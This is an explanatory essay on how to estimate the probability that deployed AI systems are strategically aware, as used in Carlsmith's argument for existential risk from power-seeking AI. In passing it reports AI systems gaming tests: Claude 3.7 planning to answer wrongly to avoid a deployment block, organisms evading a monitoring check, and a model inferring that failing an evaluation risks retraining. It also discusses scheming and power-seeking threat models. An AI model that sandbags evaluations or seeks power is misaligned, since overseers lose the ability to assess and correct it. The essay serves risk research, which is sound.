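# Estimating the probability that AI systems are strategically aware by the time they are deployed

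## The risk argument in which the estimate is used

An AI system is strategically aware if the models of the world it uses to make plans represent, fairly accurately, what would result from gaining and keeping power over people. One of the main arguments for catastrophic risk from AI depends on this property, so anyone who wants to use that argument to estimate the probability of catastrophe needs a probability that deployed systems will have it. This probability can't be measured directly, so people have to judge it from general reasons and tests of existing models, then defend their estimate to those who disagree.

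The argument has several versions. Most of what follows uses the one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith split the route to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, into six steps and assigned a probability to each.

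### Why a planner's picture of power matters

The argument starts from the observation that an agent, whatever its goal, will usually make more progress toward it with more money, computing power and influence, and will make no further progress if someone switches it off. This is called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would find the same few intermediate goals useful. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help the system by paying for research assistants, or for computers to search through possible proofs.

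Power being useful to a system does not by itself make the system seek it. More computing power would presumably have helped AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, win more games, but AlphaGo never tried to get any. It plans with a model that contains only a Go board, so no plan it evaluates could include renting a server. Carlsmith gives it as an example of a planner without strategic awareness. If a planner's model also covers companies, bank accounts and off switches, its planning can reveal that power is useful. The argument includes strategic awareness for this reason, and Carlsmith restricts his own version of instrumental convergence to systems whose planning is strategically aware.

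Strategic awareness is the main way the danger Carlsmith describes could arise, but probably not the only one. He allows that systems outside his definition might seek power too, and an OpenAI experiment shows that agents can learn to seize resources even when it is doubtful that they plan much. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned anything for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, the seekers learned to get over the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith doubts that these agents planned much, and repeated trial and reward can instil such habits without any foresight. A system would get few chances to practise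 taking control of a data centre or a government, so it would mostly have to work out in advance what that would achieve.

An agent may see that power would help it without pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals, but denies that anyone has shown that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Agents have many goals at once. For example, Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less dismissive. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much, since one often can't rank an agent's options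 by power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Carlsmith allows that a system could plan with a full understanding of the world and still never consider plans that involve seizing power. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly favours one town over another. Training might produce systems like that, but he worries that their planning would have to skip, every time, options that the system is able to see would help. He calls this "a delicate dance".

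For someone estimating strategic awareness, the dispute matters mostly because Thorstad's doubts could be counted at the wrong step of the argument. They concern what a system would do with its understanding of power, so they belong in the later steps. They are no reason to think the system will lack that understanding.

### Credence, prior, posterior and conditional probability

The numbers in Carlsmith's argument are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, and two sensible people can hold different credences in the same claim.

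Suppose Anna wants bread on a public holiday and thinks it 40% likely that the corner shop is open. This is her prior, the credence she holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. She then sees that the shop's lights are on. The lights are on 95% of the time when the shop is open, and 20% of the time when it is closed, because the owner forgets to turn them off. These are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one thing on the assumption that another holds. The probability that the shop is open with its lights on is 40% × 95% = 38%, and the probability that it is closed with its lights on is 60% × 20% = 12%. The total probability that the lights are on is therefore 50%, so Anna's credence that the shop is open should rise to 38% / 50% = 76%. This is her posterior, the credence she holds after taking the evidence into account.

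Conditional probabilities can also be multiplied to find the chance that every step in a series happens. If an open shop still has bread half the time, Anna's chance of coming home with bread was 40% × 50% = 20% when she set out, and it is 76% × 50% = 38% now (assuming that the lights are not evidence about the bread). Carlsmith's argument has the same form, with six steps.

If the windows had been dark, Anna's credence would have dropped to 4%. She thought lights and darkness equally likely, and the average of 76% and 4% is 40%, which is where she started. In general, a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In a later essay about people who grow more worried with every new AI model, Carlsmith concluded from this that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later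 double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who feels sure that next year's models will raise their credence should raise it now.

### The six premises and their numbers

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning, meaning that it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that those models include the effects of having power.

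Each premise below has a credence that assumes the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies the credences as they come.

| By 2070: | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
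| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5% |

The unrounded product is 5.1%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases of AI power-seeking that don't fit all six premises.

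He explained each figure briefly. The 65% for feasibility comes from his forecast of AI progress, which he did not argue for in the report. The 80% for incentives comes mainly from his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many tasks that people want done. He was more torn over the third premise. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any physically possible circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he was much less sure how difficult that is. For the fourth, he weighed his pessimism about reckless developers and international coordination against the likelihood that smaller accidents would give warning first. For the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) is far from the end of human control.

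Carlsmith did not claim much precision for these estimates. When he used low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In a note added in May 2022, he said his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the individual premises, so it is unclear whether he had changed his view of strategic awareness or of something else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the whole future of the human species. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because it has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises.

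### No premise of its own

The first two of Carlsmith's six premises combine strategic awareness with other conditions, and no premise covers it alone, so his credence in it is hard to infer.

Every APS system is a strategically aware planner, so someone who puts 65% on APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 must put at least 65% on strategically aware planners becoming feasible by then. The second probability could be 66% or 99%. The forecasts that Carlsmith cites next to his 65% are about when AI will match human performance or transform the economy, which suggests that most of the remaining 35% is doubt about advanced capabilities. If so, the 65% is little evidence about strategic awareness.

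The premise about incentives is more informative. The 20% doubt about it comes mainly from the possibility that combining planning with strategic awareness turns out not to be very useful, for instance because collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead. But because this doubt is about the combination, the premise could fail if future systems understood power well but did not plan, or if they planned but did not understand power.

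Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants one. The premise therefore also covers developers who aren't seeking strategic awareness but get it as a side effect of the cheapest way to build a capable system.

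Strategic awareness is even harder to see in shorter versions of the argument. In an appendix, Carlsmith cut the six premises to three, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This version omits the premise about incentives, so he could no longer assume that anyone strongly wants to build APS systems. To compensate, he lowered his credence in the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35%. Part of his doubt about the usefulness of strategic awareness is therefore now included in a credence that is nominally about safety. Thorstad uses a later wording of the six premises, also by Carlsmith, which refers only to "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems". A reader of that version would not learn that the argument requires strategic awareness.

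To reason about strategic awareness directly, we have to separate it from the properties it is bundled with and make it its own premise. The two premises that included it then need new probabilities, because their old ones already reflect some doubt that systems will be strategically aware.

### From training to deployment

Even if strategic awareness is feasible and developers have incentives to build it, the systems people use may not have it, so the estimate has to refer to a point in a system's life. Developers build today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and learns a great deal about the world in the process. Reinforcement learning is a central part of the training that follows. The system attempts a task,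 a reward signal scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the network so that it does the task better next time. The trained system is deployed when someone puts it to real use, inside or outside the company that built it.

What a system learned in training can lead it to behave differently afterward. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to gather virtual apples while monsters attacked it. It also learned to pick up shields, which was sensible, but it kept picking them up in places without monsters. No training process covers every situation a system will meet, so developers may discover some of the system's behavior only once it is in use.

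## Stating the claim precisely enough to give it a probability

The claim "Deployed AI systems will be strategically aware" is too vague to be given a probability. Two people could agree about everything a particular system can do and still disagree about whether it makes the claim true. One might require the system to understand power as well as a politician does, while the other might only require it to know that it can't finish a job after someone turns it off. They might also have different systems or dates in mind.

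### What Carlsmith's definition requires

Under Carlsmith's full definition, a system is strategically aware only if it is an agentic planner. The models it plans with must also be "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping different forms of power over people and the real world. By power he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so money and computing power count as well as political office.

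Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith indicates how much he has in mind with two questions that a system's models should let it answer about as well as humans can. One is what difference extra computing power would make to it, and the other is how people would respond if it resisted being turned off. Humans are far from perfect at this. An engineer can estimate how much faster a program would run on twice as many processors, but would be guessing about how a company would react if the program copied itself to a rented server. So a system can get a lot wrong and still qualify. Carlsmith doesn't say which humans to compare it with, though, and a data-centre manager would answer the question about computing power much better than most people.

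The system must also use the same models when it makes plans. A language model that can write a good essay about how generals seize power might not use that knowledge when it plans a product launch. A system can also write out a plan without planning. Carlsmith imagines a language model that receives a line announcing an excellent business plan and then writes one. It may only be predicting what text would come next. In his sense, it is planning only if it chooses its output to promote its objectives.

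None of this specifies how the system has to work inside. Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning is the thinking a human does to arrange a trip from New York to San Francisco, or to work out the safest way to cut down a tree. A system counts if it is similar enough that someone could predict its behavior by assuming it thinks this way, and he applies the same test to strategic awareness. The system doesn't always have to plan, or have any objectives when nobody has given it a task. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that anyone can easily tell whether it is planning. This is a problem for anyone estimating the probability, because the claim could be true without anybody being able to confirm it.

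In 2021, Carlsmith also applied the definition to systems other than AlphaGo. As he understood them, self-driving cars plan too, but they combine a route-finder that has a limited model of the world with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road. He thought neither was broad enough to answer his two questions, though he said he hadn't investigated. He was less definite about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He could imagine a similar system doing something close to planning while generating text, and warned that its output might not reveal whether it did. He said only that even if such a system had sophisticated enough models, it would have to use them in planning to meet the definition.

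The strategy game StarCraft shows why the definition mentions the real world. Players gather resources and build armies, so a program that planned well there would understand power inside the game very well. Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar, an AI system that plays StarCraft, really plans. Even if it does, it isn't strategically aware, because the game doesn't include real-world forms of power, such as money in a bank account or control over the system's off switch.

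Small changes to the definition can greatly change which systems qualify. In the Alignment Newsletter's summary of Carlsmith's report, a system is strategically aware if it models the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world. The summary omits the report's condition about accuracy, so a system would qualify even if it wrongly expected everyone to welcome its takeover of a power station.

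### Situational awareness, consciousness and wanting power

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on two aspects of it. One is how well an AI understands its training, testing and deployment in general. The other is how well a running copy of the AI can identify its current circumstances, in particular whether it can tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness).

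A system can detect tests without any understanding of power. Kovařík and colleagues describe the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and temporarily made the cars pollute less. They also describe an experiment with digital organisms, which are simulated creatures that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they checked the copying rate during particular episodes, but the organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in all the others. Neither the software nor the organisms understood what someone could do with a bank or an army. A system could also understand banks and armies very well but fail to notice that the ones it is dealing with are simulated.

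Understanding of consequences and awareness of tests can also appear in the same piece of reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was answering questions about biology. It had read in the documentation that a high score would prevent its deployment, so it planned to get some answers wrong to stay under a 50% threshold. It then wrote that the situation looked like a test of whether it would give wrong answers on purpose, so it submitted correct ones.

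Strategic awareness doesn't require consciousness either. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience and "awareness" to mean a capacity to represent and reason about oneself and one's surroundings, which researchers can measure from a system's behavior. Strategic awareness is awareness in this sense, so someone who is certain that no machine will ever have subjective experience can consistently assign a 99% probability to AI systems being strategically aware by the time they are deployed.

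Li and colleagues also use "situational awareness" in a sense from psychology, to mean having an accurate picture of one's environment and anticipating what will happen in it. They treat understanding other people's intentions as a separate category, social awareness. Under their scheme, strategic awareness would need some of both, because what happens after a system resists being turned off depends on how people respond.

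A system can understand power without wanting it. Kovařík and colleagues treat undesirable objectives, strategic reasoning and situational awareness as three separate prerequisites for an AI to scheme against its developers.

### The same phrase on a five-level scale

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, use "strategic awareness" for something else. They argue that making language models better at logical reasoning will also make them more situationally aware, because the rules of logic work just as well on premises about the model itself. Drawing on papers by Berglund and colleagues from 2023 and Laine and colleagues from 2024, they divide situational awareness into five levels:

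1. Self-recognition: the system can identify itself as an AI.
2. Context recognition: it can distinguish one context from another, such as evaluation from deployment.
3. Training awareness: it understands properties of its own training and of the rewards and constraints that shaped it.
4. Strategic awareness: it reasons about what its outputs will mean for its own future existence, modification or deployment.
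5. Self-modelling: it predicts its own behavior and the limits of its reasoning.

They give the example of a model that notices a user's questions becoming steadily more sensitive and infers that it is probably in a safety evaluation. The model knows that developers retrain systems that fail evaluations, or don't deploy them, so it concludes that failing could get it modified.

Level 4 is about the system's own future, while Carlsmith's property is about power in general. Claude 3.7's reasoning about its biology score fits level 4, at least for a moment, but doesn't show whether the model could predict the effects of controlling a company. A system that drafts plans for a government might understand budgets, courts and armies better than most ministers do, and so have most of what Carlsmith asks for, but fall short of level 4 because it never considers whether its answers will get it retrained.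 The two meanings overlap mainly in Carlsmith's question about being turned off.

Confusing Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness with Sahoo and colleagues' could distort an estimate. Sahoo and colleagues treat each level as building on the previous one, while Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a system to know how its developers trained it. So their finding that current leading models have a robust level 1 and an emerging level 2 doesn't show that strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense is still two levels away. The research they cite for that finding also dates from 2024.

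### The weights alone or the whole product

Training a language model produces a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most users never deal with the weights alone. The product they use may also include instructions, a web browser, a place to run code and notes from earlier sessions.

These additions can determine whether a system is strategically aware. Suppose a model can describe the effects of power accurately but only continues text. A programmer writes a loop that asks the model for ten plans, asks it which would best achieve the user's goal, and carries out the plan it picks. Together, the loop and the model now use the model's picture of the world to choose actions, although the weights haven't changed. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, because a planner in his sense can consist of many interacting parts that don't plan. He also leaves open that specialised systems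 could be strategically aware in combination.

For the risk argument, the claim should usually be about the whole product, because that is what acts on the world. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has reason to ask more broadly whether any product that someone is likely to build from them would be strategically aware, because strangers could then build whatever they liked around the weights.

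The estimator also has to decide whether a system must use its understanding of power or only be able to. A restaurant might use a very capable system to translate menus, and the system might never plan anything in that job. Carlsmith's definition refers to the models a system *uses* in making plans, but it doesn't require the system to plan all the time. A reasonable reading is that the system must use its understanding of power to plan in at least some of the work people give it. On that reading, the menu translator doesn't count, but the same weights might count in another product.

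### Feasible, built or deployed

Carlsmith's premises concern first systems that are feasible, then systems that people have incentives to build and deploy, and finally systems already in use. A system must be feasible before anyone can build it and built before anyone can deploy it, so the probability can only fall or stay the same from one stage to the next.

Suppose Ben puts 95% on strategically aware systems being feasible by 2030, 90% on someone having built one by then, and 80% on someone having deployed one. If he reports the 95% and a colleague uses it in a risk model as the probability of deployment, multiplying the other factors by it, the risk estimate will be almost a fifth too high.

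The gap between the last two figures should depend on what counts as deployment. If internal use counts, a developer that uses a system to write the company's software has deployed it, even while withholding it from the public. An estimator who counts only public release would have to consider how often companies keep their strongest systems to themselves, which has little to do with what the systems understand.

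The claim also needs a date. Carlsmith's deadline was 2070, and the probability that something happens by 2070 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2030. An estimate without a date can't really be shown to be wrong, because its author can always reply that the system hasn't been built yet.

A system could also become strategically aware after deployment. Some systems might keep updating their weights during use, though Carlsmith doesn't require this, and others can learn from notes they keep or documents they read. Claude 3.7 presumably learned in training that developers test models before releasing them, but it learned from the documentation that a high biology score would count against it. If a system has the general understanding and lacks only details like this, it might learn them from a few hours of reading a company's email.

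"Strategically aware when training ends" is a stricter claim than "strategically aware at some point in its first year of use", so its probability should be lower or equal. Carlsmith's argument depends on the second claim, because the inputs that might lead a system to seek power arrive after deployment. A company deciding whether to release a system can test only what exists at that point. It might therefore want to estimate both probabilities, and a large gap between them would be a reason to keep testing after release.

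### One system or at least one

"AI systems will be strategically aware" could refer to one particular system, at least one system, or all of them. The choice can affect the probability more than any disagreement about the technology.

Suppose developers deploy 20 systems and each has a 5% chance of being strategically aware. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is aware is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But if the systems are either all aware or all unaware, perhaps because they are the same model under different brand names, that probability is only 5%. The expected number of aware systems is one in both cases, but in the second it comes from a 5% chance that all 20 are aware.

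Real systems probably lie somewhere in between. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and if the main doubt is whether those methods produce strategic awareness at all, it applies to every system. But small differences in training or surrounding software might still make one system aware and leave another unaware. If the 20 systems came from four independent developers, and each developer's five systems were either all aware or all unaware, the probability that at least one system was aware would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

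Even if each AI system is likely to be strategically aware, the claim that all of them are can be improbable. If each of 20 systems has a 90% chance of being aware, independently of the rest, then it is practically certain that at least one is, but the chance that all of them are is only 12%.

Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems have the relevant properties, so "at least one" fits it best. Anyone estimating the probability then has to say which systems count, because including more systems can only raise the probability. Counting every system deployed before 2070 would include thousands of obscure experiments, one of which might be strategically aware without mattering much. It therefore makes sense to count only systems that many people use or that control something important.

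### Forecasters and reviewers who wanted a clearer definition

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected probabilities for Carlsmith's premises from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. One of them, whom the company classed as an AI expert, gave two forecasts for each question because they used two definitions of strategic awareness. The double entries distorted the group's median, so Carlsmith replaced each pair with its average.

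An average of two such forecasts isn't the forecaster's probability for either claim. It would be the right number for someone who thought each definition was equally likely to be the intended one, but that is doubt about what Carlsmith meant, not about AI. It is also hard to tell from the averages how much the definition mattered. For the premise about feasibility, the average was 91.5%. Since neither forecast can have been above 100%, neither can have been below 83%, so changing the definition moved the number by at most 17 percentage points. For the premise that building safe systems is much harder, the average was 49%, which could come from 48% and 50% or from 1% and 97%. For the premise about trillion-dollar damage, it was 0.054%, so this forecaster thought such damage very unlikely under both definitions.

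Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report also asked for a clearer definition of strategic awareness. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, wanted to know more exactly what it is, and Thorstad wanted to know how wide its scope has to be. Lifland gave the premise about incentives a probability of 90% and Thorstad gave it 20%. Some of that gap may be because they read the definition differently.

Thorstad's question is hard to answer from the definition. A robot that plans deliveries in a warehouse might know that extra battery chargers would let it deliver more parcels, and that if a worker presses the stop button, the parcels will stay on the shelf. It would then understand two forms of power over a small part of the real world, but it might know nothing about money, law or what the worker would do if the robot blocked the button. Carlsmith's phrase "different forms of power" suggests that this wouldn't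 be enough, but he doesn't say how much more the robot would need to know. He did warn that unclear concepts of agency and planning were among the most likely reasons for arguments like his to mislead.

### A claim that someone could judge

An estimator can avoid most of these problems by choosing a group of systems, a date and a test in advance. Here is one way to do it:

> On 31 December 2027, the public will be able to pay to use at least one AI system that, with the tools and memory its customers get, passes two tests. The first tests understanding. Five specialists write 50 new questions about what would happen if the system, or an organisation it works for, gained or lost money, computing power, legal authority or the ability to keep running. The system and thirty working managers answer the questions. The system passes if judges who don't know who wrote which answer give its answers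 an average score at least as high as the managers'. The second tests whether the system uses such understanding in planning. The specialists write 40 ordinary work tasks, each in two versions that differ in one fact about power, which nobody points out to the system. The system passes if, in at least 30 of the tasks, its plans differ between the versions in a way that suits the fact. If nobody has run both tests on any such system by 30 June 2028, the forecast is void.

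In one of the work tasks, the system might have to move a company's records to a new server overnight. In one version an administrator will close the system's account at midnight, and in the other at noon the next day. If the deadline is midnight, a system that understands how losing access would affect its plan will move the essential records first or arrange for a person to finish the job. The system gets no credit for trying to keep the account open, so the test doesn't reward a desire for power.

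The numbers of questions, managers and tasks are arbitrary. Someone who thinks politicians or military planners would be a better comparison than managers can use them instead, as long as they make the change before seeing any results.

A credence in this claim still differs slightly from a credence in strategic awareness, because a system might pass despite being badly wrong about some form of power the specialists didn't think of. A system might also fail on purpose, since Kovařík and colleagues warn that an AI that recognises an evaluation could underperform to hide what it can do. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Clara puts 80% on at least one public system being strategically aware by the end of 2027. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a system will pass if at least one is aware, and a 5% chance that one will pass if none is. Assuming someone runs the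 tests, her credence in the claim should be 80% × 90% + 20% × 5% = 73%.

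## Weighing the reasons for a high or a low starting credence

Clara put 80% on strategic awareness before anyone had run a test, so she must have relied on general reasons. The usual reasons concern what people want AI systems to do, what text developers train these systems on, and what training might produce unintentionally. Timing also matters, because a system that becomes aware only after months of use isn't aware at deployment.

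Many of these reasons come from arguments about properties slightly different from strategic awareness. Carlsmith (2021) mostly discussed strategic awareness together with planning, and much of the later literature is about situational awareness. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) matched Carlsmith's concept of strategic awareness with the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, though she warned that her claims were not identical to his premises. A good reason to expect one of these properties may not be a good reason to expect another, so an estimator has to check which property each reason supports.

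### Work that requires an understanding of power

Carlsmith considered usefulness the strongest reason to expect systems that plan with strategic awareness. For awareness in particular, the argument is roughly:

1. People will pay for systems that can run companies, plan military operations or direct research.
2. A system can't do this work well unless it plans with a fairly accurate picture of what different people and organisations have the power to do.
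3. Developers will try to build what people will pay for.

If all three premises are true, developers will try to build strategically aware systems, whether or not they call them that.

The second premise is the most doubtful, but it is easy to see why someone would believe it. Suppose a drug company asks a system to plan the launch of a new medicine. The regulator can forbid the sale, a rival with a patent can sue, and insurers can refuse to pay. A plan that ignores any of them will probably fail. To compare plans, the system has to predict what would happen with and without the regulator's approval, which is much like predicting the effect of having more computing power. Only some research requires this kind of prediction. Directing a laboratory does, because it involves winning grants and persuading people to share equipment, but checking a proof does not.

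Carlsmith thinks planning is especially powerful in complex, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. A company can usually launch a product only once, for example, and a government can't refight a war to compare strategies. He adds that planning may help even a system that only gives advice, such as a forecasting system that plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. But such planning often has nothing to do with power. A system that decides which rainfall records to read before predicting a harvest doesn't need to know who owns the farm. The reasons to expect planning therefore apply to more kinds of work than the reasons to expect strategic awareness.

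*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later, makes a similar argument about situational awareness. It gives the example of a robot butler, which has to know where its body is so it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so it can schedule appointments, and what its own abilities are so it can judge which tasks to accept. An assistant that works on someone's computer would need much of the same knowledge. If it answers a manager's email, it also has to know who can approve a purchase and who will be angry about missing a meeting. This is knowledge of power on a small scale, which a butler that only watered the plants wouldn't need.

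### Narrow systems and suites of modules

Specialised systems may be able to do much of this work without strategic awareness. Carlsmith himself noted that translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting people's responses didn't seem to require it, at least at the level AI had reached in 2021. Perhaps developers can divide all the work that brings real power into tasks like these.

Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), calling it comprehensive AI services. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes it as spreading general planning ability across many models, each able to plan well only in a narrow domain. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A very good translator needs to know a lot about the world, but its task is to turn one text into another, and planning for the future helps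 little with that. A system that translates a prime minister's memoirs might understand power extremely well without ever using that understanding to plan.

A collection of such services may still be strategically aware as a whole. Carlsmith's example is a suite of systems that does a chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further systems. No single system has the goal of making the company rich legally, but together they choose plans by their likely consequences. Because the suite was designed to plan, Carlsmith concludes that it would show agentic planning as well as strategic awareness.

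Whether a real suite would be strategically aware depends on what its parts represent. If the system that predicts earnings has learned how lawsuits, strikes and lost licences affect a company, the suite represents power when it plans. A suite whose earnings predictor has only learned how the weather affects ice cream sales might plan very well without being strategically aware. So the example shows that dividing a system into modules doesn't rule out strategic awareness, but not that every useful suite would have it.

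Developers could also give some of the modules' jobs to people. A manager who reads each plan and rejects the bad ones would be a real check on the suite, but one who approves everything would make little difference. Carlsmith expects competition to push companies toward fuller automation as AI systems get faster and people increasingly slow them down, but Drexler disagrees. Human involvement matters less for this estimate than for safety, because a suite can understand power even when a person has the final say.

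Narrow systems are also less practical, because someone has to build one for every task and many useful tasks come with little training data. Carlsmith suggests that it may be most efficient to train a general planner with a broad understanding of the world, then adapt it to each task with a little further training. A customer who wanted only to sort invoices would then get a system that also understood power, much as people who bought the cheapest tables in his earlier example got flammable ones.

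The existence of narrow systems is weak evidence against the claim that at least one important system will be strategically aware. Carlsmith expects that if people build strategically aware planners, many other kinds of systems will exist alongside them. A thousand translation programs don't make it much less likely that someone will also build a system to run a company. Narrow systems are stronger evidence if the claim is about a typical system or one chosen at random.

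### The record of claims that a task requires a human ability

The argument from usefulness may also be wrong about what the work requires. People plan a product launch by thinking about who has power over what, but AI systems might do it some other way. Carlsmith thinks that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI systems will need for a task from how humans do it. Someone might have expected a program to need high-level planning to write complex code or play StarCraft well, but in 2021 it was unclear whether GPT-3 or AlphaStar planned. Driving might have seemed to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of the time had little of it. Animal behavior can also mislead us, since a squirrel buries nuts for the winter, presumably without having thought about the winter.

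This is a good reason not to be very confident in the argument from usefulness, but it is weakened by the fact that the examples are game-playing programs, which can practise far more than most systems could. Cotra points out that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game *Dota*, played many more games than any human has, and arguably memorised large numbers of specific moves. Nobody can run a million corporate mergers, so a system that negotiates one has to rely more on understanding. These examples are therefore worse evidence about rare, expensive and unrepeatable tasks, which include many of the tasks that bring real power.

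Some predictions that machines would lack human-like abilities have also failed. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith observes that claims that language models could learn only shallow patterns, and would never really reason, had come to look wrong by 2023. Someone who lowers their estimate because past predictions of human-like abilities failed should also consider these failures.

### Reasons developers might avoid it

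Carlsmith gives two reasons developers might decide not to build strategically aware systems even if they would be useful. If the combination of planning and strategic awareness is dangerous, they may prefer systems without it. And if these properties make it more likely that a system deserves moral concern, some developers may not want to create something they could wrong. He thinks developers would differ in how seriously they take these considerations, and that most could ignore the moral one. If even one careless developer built such a system, the "at least one" version of the claim would be true.

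Carlsmith also noted in 2021 that existing AI systems seemed to lack planning, strategic awareness or both, and that this might indicate which kinds of system would matter most economically. Companies now sell assistants that browse the web, write software and carry out long tasks for customers, so the observation is much weaker evidence than it was.

*Scheming AIs* recommends exploring ways to avoid situational awareness as far as possible, and suggests that some valuable work, such as writing code and patching security holes, may not require it. But such work may still require some strategic awareness. A system can patch security holes without knowing which company trained it, or that it is an AI at all. It will do a better job, though, if it knows what an intruder could achieve by taking over an administrator's account, because it can then tell which hole to patch first. Preventing situational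 awareness might therefore do little to prevent strategic awareness.

### Training text that describes power

Much of the text used to pretrain language models describes how people gain, use and lose power, and a model that learns to predict this text well will learn a good deal of what it describes. So a capable language model will understand power unless its developer takes steps to prevent it, even if nobody wants a strategically aware system. Carlsmith made this argument in 2021, when he said that training on large collections of internet text seemed ill-suited to limiting what systems understand about their strategic situation.

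The argument doesn't apply to systems that learn in other ways, such as a program that learns only by playing games against itself and so never reads about a coup. The argument is also about a model's knowledge, so it doesn't show that the model will use this knowledge to plan.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives three reasons to doubt that removing the relevant text before training would prevent strategic awareness. Developers weren't doing this by default when he was writing. Some of the information would be important to the tasks they want the model to perform. And the more sophisticated a model is, the harder it is to stop it from using the remaining text to infer what they removed.

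Filtering knowledge of power out of the training data would make a model much less useful than filtering out knowledge of AI. A developer who wanted a model to know nothing about AI could delete articles about language models, computer science textbooks and a lot of science fiction. A developer who wanted to remove what the internet reveals about power would have to delete the news, most history, contract law, company reports and every story in which one person controls another. The resulting model would be useless for almost any job that involved people. Filtering is therefore a much stronger objection to expecting situational awareness than to expecting strategic awareness.

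A developer could try the narrower step of removing only what would tell a model about its own position. The model might then know how generals keep their armies loyal but not that it is a program somebody can switch off, so it would fail the second of Carlsmith's two questions. Cotra doubts that this would work on a very capable model. She thinks that censoring the most obvious clues would leave many less obvious ones, and that removing everything the model could use to work out its situation would dramatically reduce its economic value. A model that had never read about AI would still have clues, because it would receive instructions in English and know that computers run programs and stop when they lose power.

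Neither Cotra nor Carlsmith tested this experimentally, but a developer could train one model on ordinary text and another of the same size on text that never mentions AI, then ask both what would happen if someone disconnected the computers they run on. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would have worked at that size. The developer could repeat the comparison with larger models. If Carlsmith is right about inference, the difference should shrink as the models get more capable.

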